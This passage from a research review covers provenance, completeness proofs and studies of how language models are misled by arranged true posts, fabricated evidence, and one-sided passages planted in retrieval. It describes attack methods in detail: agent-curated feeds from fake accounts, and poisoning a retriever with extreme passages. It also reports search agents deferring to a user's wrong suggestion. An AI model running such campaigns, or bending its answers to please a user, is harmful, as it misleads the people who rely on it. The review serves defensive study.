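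Another argument for recording provenance is that people often use it to discover that something is missing. If an AI-written review of vilazodone lists the two published trials as its sources, a reader can compare them with the seven in the FDA's files. Without the list, the reader wouldn't know where to start. Software can also enforce rules about provenance, but it can't guarantee that a system has all the relevant evidence. A provenance standard may therefore be better, because systems can meet it.

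These are good reasons to insist on provenance, but the vilazodone review also shows why provenance isn't enough. The review could meet all three conditions, by naming both of its sources, setting out every step of its reasoning and using no unauthorised inputs, and still make the drug look better than the full evidence does. Only a reader who already knew about the FDA's files would notice. Bhattarai and Vu argue that their conditions are necessary for valid science with AI, which allows that other conditions may be needed too.

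Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, also rely on signed provenance to protect what they call epistemic integrity. They want each web page to carry a verifiable record of how closely a human supervised its production, because they fear that models will increasingly write pages based on other models' pages. Such a record could help an agent discount poorly supervised pages, but the agent would still lack any findings that nobody put online.

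### Proving that nothing was withheld

Hashes can also prove that an answer leaves out nothing from a given collection. Suppose a drug trial registry signs its list of trials every night, and other companies run websites that search the list. A researcher wants every trial registered in March, but she doesn't trust the website she is using. The proof takes four steps:

1. The registry sorts its entries by date and hashes each one. It hashes these hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the registry signs the last hash, its root.
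2. The website sends the researcher all the March entries. It adds the last entry before March, the first one after it, and the few other hashes she needs to recompute the root.
3. She recomputes the root. If it matches the signed one, the entries are genuine and she knows each one's position in the list.
4. She checks that the positions run consecutively from the last entry before March to the first one after it. If they do, the website hasn't dropped anything in between.

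Computer scientists call this an authenticated query result. It takes little computation, because connecting one entry to the root takes only about 20 hashes, even in a list of a million entries. The researcher still has to trust the registry to have sorted the list properly.

An append-only log uses the same kind of tree, but new entries always go at the end. Each time the log grows, its operator publishes a new signed root and a short proof that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. Anyone who kept an earlier root can tell if the operator has since deleted or altered an entry it covers. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so users need to compare the roots they have received.

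Neither technique can force anyone to add an entry. That requires someone to make unlogged items worthless. Chrome does this with the certificates that identify public websites, rejecting any that lack evidence of logging. Medical journals tried something similar when they refused to publish unregistered trials.

An append-only log of an agent's tool calls could reveal selective reporting that a signed result can't. If an agent analyses a dataset in twenty ways and reports only the one significant result, that result may still be genuine. But if every analysis has to pass through a gateway that logs it first, a reader can see the other nineteen. The log still wouldn't include analyses the agent ran outside the gateway.

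A completeness proof covers only a stated collection. A website could prove that it had returned every vilazodone trial in the public registry, but the five unpublished trials might still be missing. He and Yu acknowledge the same limit in their own system, saying that enough support to satisfy the rules does not guarantee "global completeness".

Proofs of this kind are harder to build for retrieval-augmented generation. The search program usually converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. The ranking changes with every question, so nobody can sort the passages in advance and check the ones next to each result. To prove that it returned the three closest passages, the server has to show that every other passage is further from the question.

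The user could recompute every score from a signed copy of the collection, or the server could supply a succinct proof, a short certificate that a program ran correctly on certain data. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the program. Many search programs also skip most of the collection to save time, and a certificate for one of them would prove only that it took its usual shortcuts. No such proof would have helped the employee who asked about parental leave, because the passage she needed really did rank fourth.

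## True posts arranged to suggest a false story

A completeness proof needs a defined collection, and a social media feed doesn't have one. An AI assistant summarising posts about a plane crash can only use the posts that reach it, and anyone can add more. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether someone could lead such an assistant to a false conclusion by posting only true statements.

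### Local truth and global lie

The paper uses two definitions. An item has "local truth" if it is fully consistent with what really happened. A set of items is a "global lie" if it makes a reader find a false story more credible than the true one:

P(false story | items) > P(true story | items)

These probabilities are the reader's own, so the same posts can be a global lie for one reader and not for another. A reader who knew how someone had picked the posts could take that into account, as with the coin flips.

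Suppose a town library buys a coffee machine, and these four posts appear over two days:

- The library's new coffee machine is up and running!
- The library is shut this afternoon.
- There's an electrician's van outside the library.
- Somebody has unplugged the library's coffee machine.

The library shuts every Wednesday afternoon, the electrician was working in the flat upstairs, and a cleaner had unplugged the coffee machine to mop behind it. But many readers would conclude from the posts that the machine had damaged the wiring. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, because none of the posts mentions a fault and readers infer the false cause themselves. The order of the posts encourages this inference, since a van that turned up before the coffee machine would not look like a consequence of it.

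### The experiment

Hu and colleagues used an existing collection of tweets about six news events: the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris, the Sydney café siege, the Ferguson protests, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings crash, and Vladimir Putin's temporary absence from public view. They had 4,950 items labelled "true" or "non-rumour" to use as evidence, and 1,090 rumours as targets. For each rumour, a team of AI agents selected and reworded some of the evidence, arranged it as a series of short posts, and checked it against the original tweets. Simulated accounts then published the posts as if unconnected people had written them. No real users or platforms were involved.

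The researchers had fourteen models act as neutral analysts. Each model read the feed and wrote its interpretation of what had happened. The researchers named the rumour only after this step, then asked for a verdict on it. They ran five separate copies of each model on each rumour.

On average, the proprietary models accepted the rumour 74.4% of the time and the open-weight models, which anyone can download, 70.6%. Claude 3 Haiku accepted it most often (91.5%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 least often (42.4%).

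In the Charlie Hebdo attack, the gunmen killed journalists inside the building before they killed Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, but one rumour was that he died first. The posts placed Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death, and a model assigned 0.92 confidence to the claim that he had died first. In the Sydney case, a model treated a report that someone had counted 13 people as a count of the hostages.

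The researchers named the rumour before asking the models for a verdict, so these rates don't show how often a model would have come up with it unprompted. The main results also have no baseline for how often the models would accept the same rumours after reading ordinary posts or no posts.

The closest thing to a baseline is a test on the Charlie Hebdo rumours in which a single model selected and arranged all the posts from one prompt. Acceptance was 26.8%, compared with 77.0% for the full team. When the team skipped only the step that ordered the posts, acceptance was still 69.7%, though the draft it used already told the story in some order. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), the group's November follow-up, notes that these versions also differed in their prompts and in how many times they called a model.

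Having more true tweets to choose from may have helped. The two events with the fewest tweets, Putin's absence (112) and the Germanwings crash (325), also had the lowest acceptance rates. Six events are too few to be sure, but a propagandist with more studies to choose from would have the same advantage.

With GPT-4.1-mini as the reader, acceptance of the false story peaked when the feed had 11 to 15 posts and fell at 16 to 20. Hu and colleagues suggest that very short feeds give the reader too little to build a story from, and that long ones contain contradictions. Feeds of different lengths also had different content, so the number of posts may not fully explain the result.

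Finally, the targets included unverified rumours as well as false ones. A model that accepts an unverified rumour has gone beyond its evidence, but it might turn out to be right. The January paper marked all six of its worked examples as false, while the follow-up labels them only as rumours and describes what the models did as "unsupported acceptance". This description is better, and accepting a claim without support is still a failure of justification.

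### Votes and judges

The researchers then tried to catch the errors in two ways. One was a majority vote, which accepted a rumour if at least three of the five copies did. The other was an AI judge that read the original posts together with the copies' reports. According to the follow-up, the vote still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models, and the judge accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

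A vote can't help much when all the copies have read the same posts. If each copy had accepted 70% of the rumours and their mistakes had been independent, a majority would have accepted about 84%. The actual figures were close to those for single copies, which suggests that the copies mostly accepted the same rumours. A user who hears that five analysts agree may well think the claim has five sources, when all five analysts read the same feed.

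The judge was a weak check. It was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, though the January paper compares it to a professional editorial board. As the analyst, the same model accepted 76.8% of the rumours.

### Whether reasoning makes models easier to mislead

The January paper also claims that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. When the researchers told two small open-weight models to reason step by step about the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance rose from 67.8% to 70.9% in one and from 77.0% to 81.7% in the other. These increases are small and come from one event. The second model's starting figure also doesn't match the main results, which list 74.9% for that model on that event and 77.0% for a larger version of it.

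Comparing whole models gives a mixed picture. The table shows the percentage of rumours each model accepted across all six events.

| Family | Smallest or oldest | Middle | Largest or newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Nano: 85.5 | Mini: 72.7 | Full: 65.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 3: 91.5 | 3.5: 76.7 | 4.5: 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion: 55.4 | 7 billion: 67.1 | 14 billion: 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small versions) | 1.5 billion: 71.6 | 7 billion: 79.2 | 14 billion: 76.8 |

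The DeepSeek models, which their developers trained to reason at length, were more susceptible than Qwen models of the same size. But the larger GPT-4.1 models and the newer Claude models were less susceptible than smaller or older versions. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the companies' safety training but did not test that explanation. Size and reasoning ability are different, so the GPT-4.1 figures don't refute the claim, but they make it hard to accept as a general rule about more capable models.

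*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the claim some support. Adding a single sentence, meant to be true to the source, often made models abandon a correct answer. On medical questions, all five reasoning models were more susceptible to this than their ordinary counterparts, but the results on software security questions were mixed. All the models in these comparisons were open-weight.

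*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison by testing one model, Qwen-Turbo, with its reasoning switched on and off. When the model saw fabricated evidence for false claims, its belief in them was 23.1% higher with reasoning on. When it saw the claims without any evidence, reasoning made it slightly more sceptical. Reasoning therefore seems to have made the model easier to mislead with a well-constructed case. This is plausible, since a model that works harder to connect its evidence will also find more connections that aren't there, but a result from one model isn't enough to establish it.

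### Newer models and real video frames

Nobody seems to have rerun the text experiment on models released in 2026, and the November follow-up used the same 14 models. The closest test is *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used images instead of tweets. The researchers took unaltered frames from 61 videos of events such as rescues, emergencies and rocket launches. AI agents chose and ordered the frames and wrote captions describing what each one showed, aiming to make a model accept a claim that the full video contradicts. For example, images of residents waiting and of a rescue boat leaving can suggest that rescuers abandoned the residents if the sequence omits the evacuation in between.

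Across 544 cases, GPT-6 Sol accepted the false claim 62.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 63.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 48.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest rate of the six proprietary models, at 70.4%. Newer models are therefore still vulnerable to this kind of deception, at least when it uses pictures.

This study has the baselines that the first one lacked:

| What the six proprietary models saw | Average acceptance of the false claim |
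|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.45% |
| Frames sampled from the whole video, in order | 7.61% |
| Frames sampled from the whole video, shuffled | 7.92% |
| The arranged feed | 61.93% |

The arranged feed caused most of the errors. Shuffling the sampled frames made almost no difference, so the choice of frames probably caused much of the effect. The comparison doesn't isolate how much the order of the chosen frames added, because the arranged feeds differed from the samples in both the choice and the order of frames.

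Accurate captions gave some protection. On the aerospace videos, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 72.1% of the false claims when it saw only the images and 63.7% when it saw the full feed with captions. A caption that identifies what is in a picture leaves less to guess, but it doesn't show what was in the frames left out of the feed.

A stronger judge also helped. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the images together with GPT-6 Sol's reports, acceptance fell from 61.9% to 39.7%, which is still about five times the rate for frames sampled in order.

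A smaller test on emergency videos shows that a judge can also make things worse. A judge that saw only the feed accepted 42.1% of the false claims that the first model had rejected. In another version, the judge saw the first model's verdicts, and its rate of false acceptances was 69.4%. Adding that model's confidence and reasons, which contained no new evidence about the event, barely changed the rate, to 68.1%. But the share of all cases in which the judge accepted the claim with high confidence rose from 30.6% to 68.1%, so it now made every remaining error with high confidence.

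### How genuine the posts were

The phrase "lying with truths" suggests that the models received genuine inputs. For the text experiment, this is only partly right.

AI agents wrote the posts using facts from real tweets, so anyone who compared a post with the tweets behind it could have seen the rewording. The agent that checked the posts for accuracy belonged to the team trying to deceive the reader, so the check was not independent. Some drafts came close to stating the rumour outright, which left the reader little to infer. One rumour was that the Ottawa gunman was a convert to Islam, and the draft said that reports had mentioned a conversion. Another was that journalists had been told to stay in Moscow for a big announcement, and the draft said that journalists had been asked to stay and that people expected a major statement.

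The accounts were fake as well. Each post did come from the account that published it, so a signature from that account would have been valid. But one operator controlled all the accounts and presented them as separate people. This can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose each independent report of a power cut doubles the odds that there was one. Five such reports multiply the odds by 32, but if one person wrote all five, the last four may add nothing.

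The same applies to posts that report different things. If four strangers each happen to post about the library on the same two days, something unusual may well be going on there. But the coincidence is very weak evidence of that if one person picked the four posts out of thousands because they fit together.

Checks on authorship might therefore have caught part of the deception. A platform could have found that one operator ran the accounts, and a record of each post's origin could have led the reader back to the original tweets. It isn't known how much the models relied on the appearance of separate sources. *VisualMontage* says that finding out would require a matched test that presents the same posts in the same order under different publishers' names.

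Even with those checks, someone could post from a single account under their own name, link to every original and still choose misleading ones. The images in *VisualMontage* are a better test of this, because nobody had altered them. An independent audit by Claude Haiku 5.5 found that 92.65% of the feeds had authentic images, faithful captions and no single post that was too suggestive. Counting only successes with feeds that passed, the proprietary models' average falls from 61.9% to 56.9%. So the deception doesn't depend on rewording the evidence, although these feeds also used fake accounts.

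### Checking the step from posts to conclusion

Inspecting posts one at a time is a poor defence, because much of a post's effect depends on the posts around it. In their follow-up, Hu and colleagues found the post in each misleading feed that most increased a model's belief in the rumour. Removing that post reversed the model's acceptance of the rumour in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. But adding the same posts to ordinary feeds about the same event did not reliably increase the model's belief.

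Automatic detectors perform poorly for similar reasons. On the sports videos in *VisualMontage*, a detector that checked images one by one flagged 9.5% of the misleading feeds and 11.9% of the harmless ones, which is no better than guessing. One that checked whole sequences did a little better, flagging 21.4% of the misleading feeds and 9.5% of the harmless ones.

The follow-up proposes checking whether the posts prove the conclusion, regardless of their effect on the reader. Suppose the claim is that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers make this plausible, but an official closure notice would prove it. A program called Grounded Monitor uses a language model to label whether each post, if accurate, would prove the claim by itself. The program warns the reader if the posts strongly suggest a claim but none of them would prove it.

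The monitor issued warnings for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and only 4.4% of feeds that listed real posts in chronological order. It did worse when the researchers arranged posts around true claims in the same way, finding direct support in only 38.8% of those feeds. Some of the others may have supported their claims through several posts together, which the monitor doesn't check. It would therefore also warn about sound conclusions that depend on combined evidence, such as a doctor's diagnosis based on five symptoms.

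With the monitor and the option of answering "uncertain", four small models made the right decision 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more often. But the test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that never accepted anything would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% when the researchers replaced the real names with fictional ones, and lower with the real names. Much of the gain could therefore come from accepting fewer claims of both kinds.

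### When the evidence is invented

Wan and colleagues studied a related problem with a test called MisBelief, in which the supporting evidence is itself made up. They used GPT-4.1 to turn real news articles into false claims, some blatant and some subtle. AI agents then invented evidence for each claim, such as expert statements or leaked reports, and revised it until it looked credible. The test has 4,800 claims, spread evenly across eight subjects and three difficulty levels.

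Seven models, counting Qwen-Turbo with and without reasoning as two, rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The evidence raised their scores by 93.0% on average, though that percentage is a little hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, not 0. GPT-5's average score for the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91, or from doubt to fairly firm belief. The quality of the fabrication mattered, since unrevised evidence instead lowered that score to 1.72.

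The invented evidence also affected the models' advice. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 29% of 800 questions, often from something cautious to something riskier.

Authenticity checks would reveal much more in MisBelief than in the true posts. A reader could check whether the quoted expert exists, or whether the organisation ever issued the leaked report, but the models in this test had only the text. The facts in the library posts would hold up even if a reader checked them with the people who wrote the posts.

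Wan and colleagues propose a defence in which a separate model reads the evidence first and writes a warning about what it seems designed to make the reader believe. The warning might point out selective quotation, for example. The main model reads the warning before the evidence. With GPT-4.1 writing the warnings, belief scores fell by 31.8% on average, and GPT-5's score for the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. GPT-4.1 had also generated the evidence, which may have made it unusually good at spotting its misleading techniques. Warnings from the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B reduced belief by only 11.0%.

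A warning of this kind could in principle help with true posts too, because it doesn't depend on finding a false statement. But deceptive intent is hard to tell from ordinary advocacy. To show that models can recognise intent, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the invented evidence, and it identified about 99% as supporting the claim directly or indirectly. However, honest evidence for a true claim also supports it. All 4,800 claims were false, so the falling scores can't show whether the warnings would also make a model doubt a true, well-supported claim.

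## One-sided true passages in retrieval

An AI system that answers from a document collection usually reads only a few passages per question. The search program that picks them can return a one-sided selection even if every passage is true and nobody has arranged them to suggest a false story the way the AI agents arranged the posts about news events.

### How passages compete for a place

The lists of numbers that the search program, or retriever, compares are called embeddings, and texts with similar meanings have similar ones. A common way to score a passage is cosine similarity:

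similarity = (E(question) · E(passage)) / (‖E(question)‖ × ‖E(passage)‖)

E is the embedding. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom cancels out the lists' overall size. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the language model answers from a fixed number of the highest-scoring passages. Five is a common number.

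Suppose a town's AI assistant has five passages on whether to ban cars from the high street. A campaign group then adds five articles in favour. All of them are true, and each opens with the question almost word for word. These similarity scores are invented:

| Passage | Position | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Five campaign articles | For | 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.83, 0.82 |
| Resident's article | For | 0.80 |
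| Shopkeepers' letter | Against | 0.78 |
| Bus company's statement | Against | 0.74 |
| Council's traffic count | Neutral | 0.71 |
| Cycling club's report | For | 0.69 |

Before the campaign, the model read two passages for the ban, two against and one neutral. Now it reads only the campaign's articles. Nobody has deleted or altered anything, and a proof that the retriever returned the five closest passages would still be valid.

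This happens because the retriever scores each passage only against the question. It doesn't compare passages with each other, so it doesn't detect that the four articles it has already picked make the same argument. The shopkeepers' letter scores lower because it is about takings and deliveries, and its opposing view does nothing to raise its score.

If the campaign had added only two articles, they would have displaced the traffic count and the cycling club's report, and the model would still have read both objections. Without a campaign, five enthusiastic residents writing independently could crowd out the shopkeepers just as well.

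### Measuring a passage's stance

Wu and Saxena tested deliberate crowding out in *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025, since revised). They used embeddings to measure how strongly a passage takes one side.

They start with several passages that take different views on the same topic. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the direction in which the passages' embeddings vary most. Because the topic is the same throughout, Wu and Saxena expect this to be the main axis of disagreement. A passage's polarization score is its position along that axis:

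PS(passage) = u · E(passage)

Here u is a unit vector that points along the axis. If embeddings had only two numbers and u were (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.5, 0.5) would score 0.70 and one at (−0.5, −0.1) would score −0.46. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The sign of the score shows which side a passage is on, but not whether that side is right.

To check the score, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on 50 questions, from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. The average rank correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.91, where 1 means both put the passages in exactly the same order. That is very good agreement, though with another model. An earlier study had compared this kind of rating with human judgments, but nobody knows how much the score has to change to change a reader's mind.

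### What five added passages did

The attacker has a language model write passages with a range of views on a question, then adds versions of the most extreme passages to the collection. The attack requires no expertise in the topic and no access to the existing documents.

The main test used 452 open-ended questions and 4,662 real Wikipedia pages. The retriever gave the model five passages per question. When Wu and Saxena added one passage, it made up 19% to 20% of the retrieved passages. When they added five, these made up 92% to 93%. Recall, the share of relevant original passages that reached the model, fell from 0.64 to about 0.06.

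The answers shifted in the direction of the passages. The table shows the change in their average score with five added passages, as a percentage of the average size of the scores before the attack.

| Model | Passages favouring one side | Passages favouring the other |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 132% | 179% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion parameters) | 125% | 203% |
| GPT-4.1 | 115% | 185% |

For the DeepSeek model, the average score of the retrieved passages moved by about 0.11 in one direction and 0.16 in the other. The answers moved by about 0.08 and 0.12, roughly 70% as far. The prompt had told the model to think critically and form its own conclusion, but this evidently didn't help much.

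More competing passages may offer some protection. On a set of Reddit discussions with around fifty relevant passages per question, five added passages shifted the answers by only 31% to 35%. The main test had around ten relevant passages per question, but the two datasets differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Whether the passages were true

Wu and Saxena ran the passages through WikiCheck, an automated fact-checker that compares single sentences with Wikipedia. It reached no verdict on about 70% of sentences, both in ordinary passages and in those the attacker added. Of the rest, it rated 63% as supported in the ordinary passages and 73% to 79% in the added ones. A filter based on these results would have favored the attacker's passages.

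The checker also marked 37% of the checkable sentences in ordinary passages as refuted. Those passages came from Wikipedia, so most of these verdicts are probably mistakes. The checker reads sentences one at a time, and some are true only in context. Because it probably makes so many mistakes, it can't establish that the added passages were true. A model wrote those passages to be persuasive, and some of the 21% to 27% of their checkable sentences that the checker marked as refuted may well have been false.

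Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) have better evidence on this point in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They used 210 disputed questions on 42 topics and prepared 588 one-sided documents, half for each side. Two people independently assessed 252 of them. After further review of any doubtful ones, they judged that all 252 made checkable claims supported by their sources and clearly took the intended side.

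A separate model labelled each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels. With Claude Opus 4.8 writing the answers, adding seven documents in favour per topic moved the average to +0.373, which means answers in favour outnumbered answers against by about 37 in every 100. Adding seven documents against moved it to −0.325. The seven documents made up 18.9% of the debate documents on a typical topic. Adding two per topic moved the average less, to +0.115 or −0.129.

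Models from DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot and Google also moved towards whichever side had the extra documents. Google's Gemma-4-31B was less affected by documents against the proposal, averaging −0.095.

The same model gave different answers to the same questions depending on which side had supplied more documents. These questions have no agreed answer, so a shift in stance isn't necessarily an error, and neither study shows that the models came to believe something false. But a reader has poor grounds for treating such an answer as a summary of the evidence, even if every sentence in it is true.

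### Ranking for variety

One defence is to make the retriever compare the passages with each other. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) picks them one at a time, subtracting a penalty for resembling a passage it has already picked:

score = λ × similarity to question − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to a picked passage

λ is usually set to 0.5, as it is in these tests. In the high street example, the first pick is still the campaign article, with a similarity of 0.88. If the next campaign article has a similarity of 0.95 to the first pick and the shopkeepers' letter has a similarity of 0.60 to the first pick, the next article scores 0.43 − 0.475 = −0.045 and the letter scores 0.39 − 0.30 = 0.09, so the letter moves ahead.

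Irrelevant passages also benefit. A report about a car park in another town, with a similarity of 0.55 to the question and 0.20 to the first pick, would score 0.175 and rank above them both.

Wu and Saxena compared MMR with SMART, a more elaborate method that also looks for conflicts between passages, and with their own filter, BiasDef. These results are for the DeepSeek model with five added passages. Where a result is a range or pair of figures, it includes both directions of attack.

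| Method | Places taken by added passages | Recall without attack | Recall under attack | Shift in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 92–93% | 0.64 | 0.06–0.07 | 125%, 203% |
| MMR | 22–23% | 0.34 | 0.26–0.27 | 87%, 118% |
| SMART | 21% | 0.35 | 0.26–0.27 | 80%, 105% |
| BiasDef | 19% | 0.56 | 0.48 | 28%, 12% |

MMR and SMART kept out most of the added passages but nearly halved recall when there was no attack. When the attacker added only one passage, the answers shifted by 89% and 124% under MMR, compared with 67% and 92% under ordinary ranking. This is because MMR favors passages that differ from the rest, as a single extreme passage does.

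Yang and colleagues point out that variety also doesn't guarantee balance. If the campaign's five articles were about noise, air quality, road deaths, cafés and children's play, MMR might select all five because their topics differ.

### Filtering by stance

BiasDef relies on added passages having two things in common. They match the question unusually closely, and they lean the same way. The filter retrieves more candidates than the model will read, and works out each one's similarity to the question and its polarization score. It then tries different similarity cut-offs, looking for a point where the passages above the line have very different stances from those below it. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

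KL = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

The range of polarization scores is divided into narrow bands. P(i) is the share of passages above the cut-off that fall in band i, and Q(i) is the share of those below it. If P(i) equals Q(i) in every band, the result is zero.

The filter marks passages above the chosen cut-off as suspects. It clears those whose stance resembles that of the passages below the cut-off, then marks any lower-ranked passages that closely resemble the remaining suspects. It removes all the suspects and gives the model the best of the remaining passages. Wu and Saxena prove that the divergence has a peak at the right cut-off if every added passage is closer to the question than every ordinary one and also lies beyond all the ordinary ones on the same side.

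Real passages overlap more than that. BiasDef removed every added passage for over 70% of questions. When five passages were added, they escaped the filter about 20% of the time if they fitted the expected pattern and 60% to 67% of the time if they didn't. These detailed figures, like those in the table, come from an earlier version of the paper. The revised version reports that BiasDef reduces bias in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6.

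A more basic problem is that a real consensus can look like an attack. One of Wu and Saxena's examples is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. Good passages will mostly match that question closely and lean the same way, because the evidence favors one answer. BiasDef didn't weaken the average stance of the answers when there was no attack, but that average covers hundreds of open-ended questions and doesn't show what happens on a settled one.

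### Reserving places for each side

Yang and colleagues use a more direct method. A small model labels the top twenty passages as for, against or neutral, and the system reserves two places for each side and one for a neutral passage. If it can't fill a place, it looks as far down as the fiftieth passage. They also tried adding a warning to the prompt, telling the model that its material might be one-sided and that it should weigh the strongest evidence from both sides. These are the average stances with seven added documents per topic:

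| What the model received | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five passages | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five passages and a warning | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Reserved places | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Reserved places and a warning | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The warning did little by itself, probably because it doesn't include the content of the missing passages. Reserved places worked much better, since they bring in passages from the other side. In the high street example, the model would read two campaign articles, the shopkeepers' letter, the bus company's statement and the traffic count.

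But this method can't help if passages supporting the other side are missing from the collection or ranked below fiftieth. The system then fills the empty places with the highest-ranked passages. It also gives both sides equal space, which is reasonable for the disputed questions in the test. For the HPV vaccine, however, two passages for each side could make a well-supported conclusion look evenly disputed.

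### When nobody has planted anything

In both studies, someone deliberately added documents. A test using only existing, unaltered documents would show how often ordinary ranking alone produces a one-sided selection. People could label the stance of every page in a fixed collection, then have a model answer from the top five pages, a balanced five, and the whole collection. Any consistent difference in its answers would come from the selection alone.

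The closest published test is *DeepTRACE*, in which Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put debate questions to public AI search products that used the live web. They called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. This standard is lenient, since a single sentence of objection is enough to pass, yet 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 63.1% from YouChat's and 94.8% from Copilot's.

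These products have changed a lot since 2025. The test also can't show that retrieval caused the results, because the questions were worded to favour one side and a model might have just agreed with the user. The evidence on some of the questions may also have favoured one side.

A newer study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), compared four major platforms and found that each strongly favored certain websites, though it didn't measure stance. Two people who ask the same question on different platforms may therefore get answers based on different sources, even if no one tried to influence either answer.

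### What a model remembers

A language model might recall from its training the objections that its retriever missed. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Their test, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others give 27 August. The models had to answer from memory, without documents or web search.

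The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions, gave only one for 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%. Its answers were therefore nearly always relevant, but they often left out one account. For 206 questions (18.8%), no model gave both accounts.

Larger models gave complete answers more often. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate rose from 1.7% for the smallest to 32.3% for the largest. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by 14 percentage points, which suggests that it had stored some of the missing accounts but left them out when it answered without reasoning. Reasoning slightly hurt the two smallest Qwen models. In some cases, a model's reasoning treated one account as the consensus and dropped the other.

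Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a large web collection supported each account. Having more documents for the less common account was correlated with more complete answers, while having more for the common account was mainly correlated with answers that gave only one account. They don't know what each model was trained on, so these are only correlations. Still, they suggest that a model's memory may be least useful for filling the gaps in retrieval when those gaps are largest, because a view that few documents express is easy to miss in both training and retrieval.

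Disagreements over a birthday differ from arguments about public policy, though, because one of the dates may be a mistake, and leaving out a mistake does no harm. Models have also probably learned the main arguments about banning cars much better than they have learned obscure dates.

A model may know the arguments but not use them. Yang and colleagues told their models to answer only from the retrieved documents, so a model that followed instructions couldn't have added an objection from memory. We can learn little from their results about whether memory would help. Wu and Saxena's prompt left more room for models to use memory, but the answers still shifted most of the way toward the passages' position.

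### Agents that look for the other side

In those tests, the opposing passages were still in the collection, but the system searched only once. An AI agent can search again and look specifically for objections. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) studied how well this works. They built fictional collections of 19 to 29 very short documents each and had ten models answer questions by searching the collections and opening documents.

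In one test, the first page of results had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models clearly more likely to give that answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the order had no detectable effect on nine of them.

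The agents in this test could make only three tool calls, just enough to search once and open the two conflicting documents. An agent that did this had seen one document on each side, so declining to choose was sensible, and some models declined most of the time. The models that picked the first answer had no good reason to prefer it.

In another test, closer to how people use search, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) were about as accurate as they were without the suggestion, but six others did worse. The table shows how many percentage points each measure fell.

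| Model | Correct answers | Searches that turned up opposing evidence | Opposing evidence opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. Luna tended to include the user's suggested name in its searches, so the keyword search returned documents containing that name. Qwen3-Next usually found the evidence but often didn't open it. The other three models usually opened it and still gave more wrong answers. Xiao and Yu note that, besides confirmation bias, trust in the user or a tendency to please the user could explain the drop in accuracy.

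They then told the agents to search for evidence against their leading answer before finishing. Qwen3-Next opened opposing evidence 22.5 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points although it opened hardly any more opposing evidence, so the instruction probably changed how the model weighed what it had already read. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

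An agent with this instruction could well find the shopkeepers' letter by searching for objections to the car ban. It would then have to weigh one letter against five articles, and it might not know that all five came from the same campaign.

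## Debates with verified quotations

An agent can search for objections alone, or an opponent can raise them. In debate, two debaters argue for different answers to a question and a judge picks one. AI researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do.

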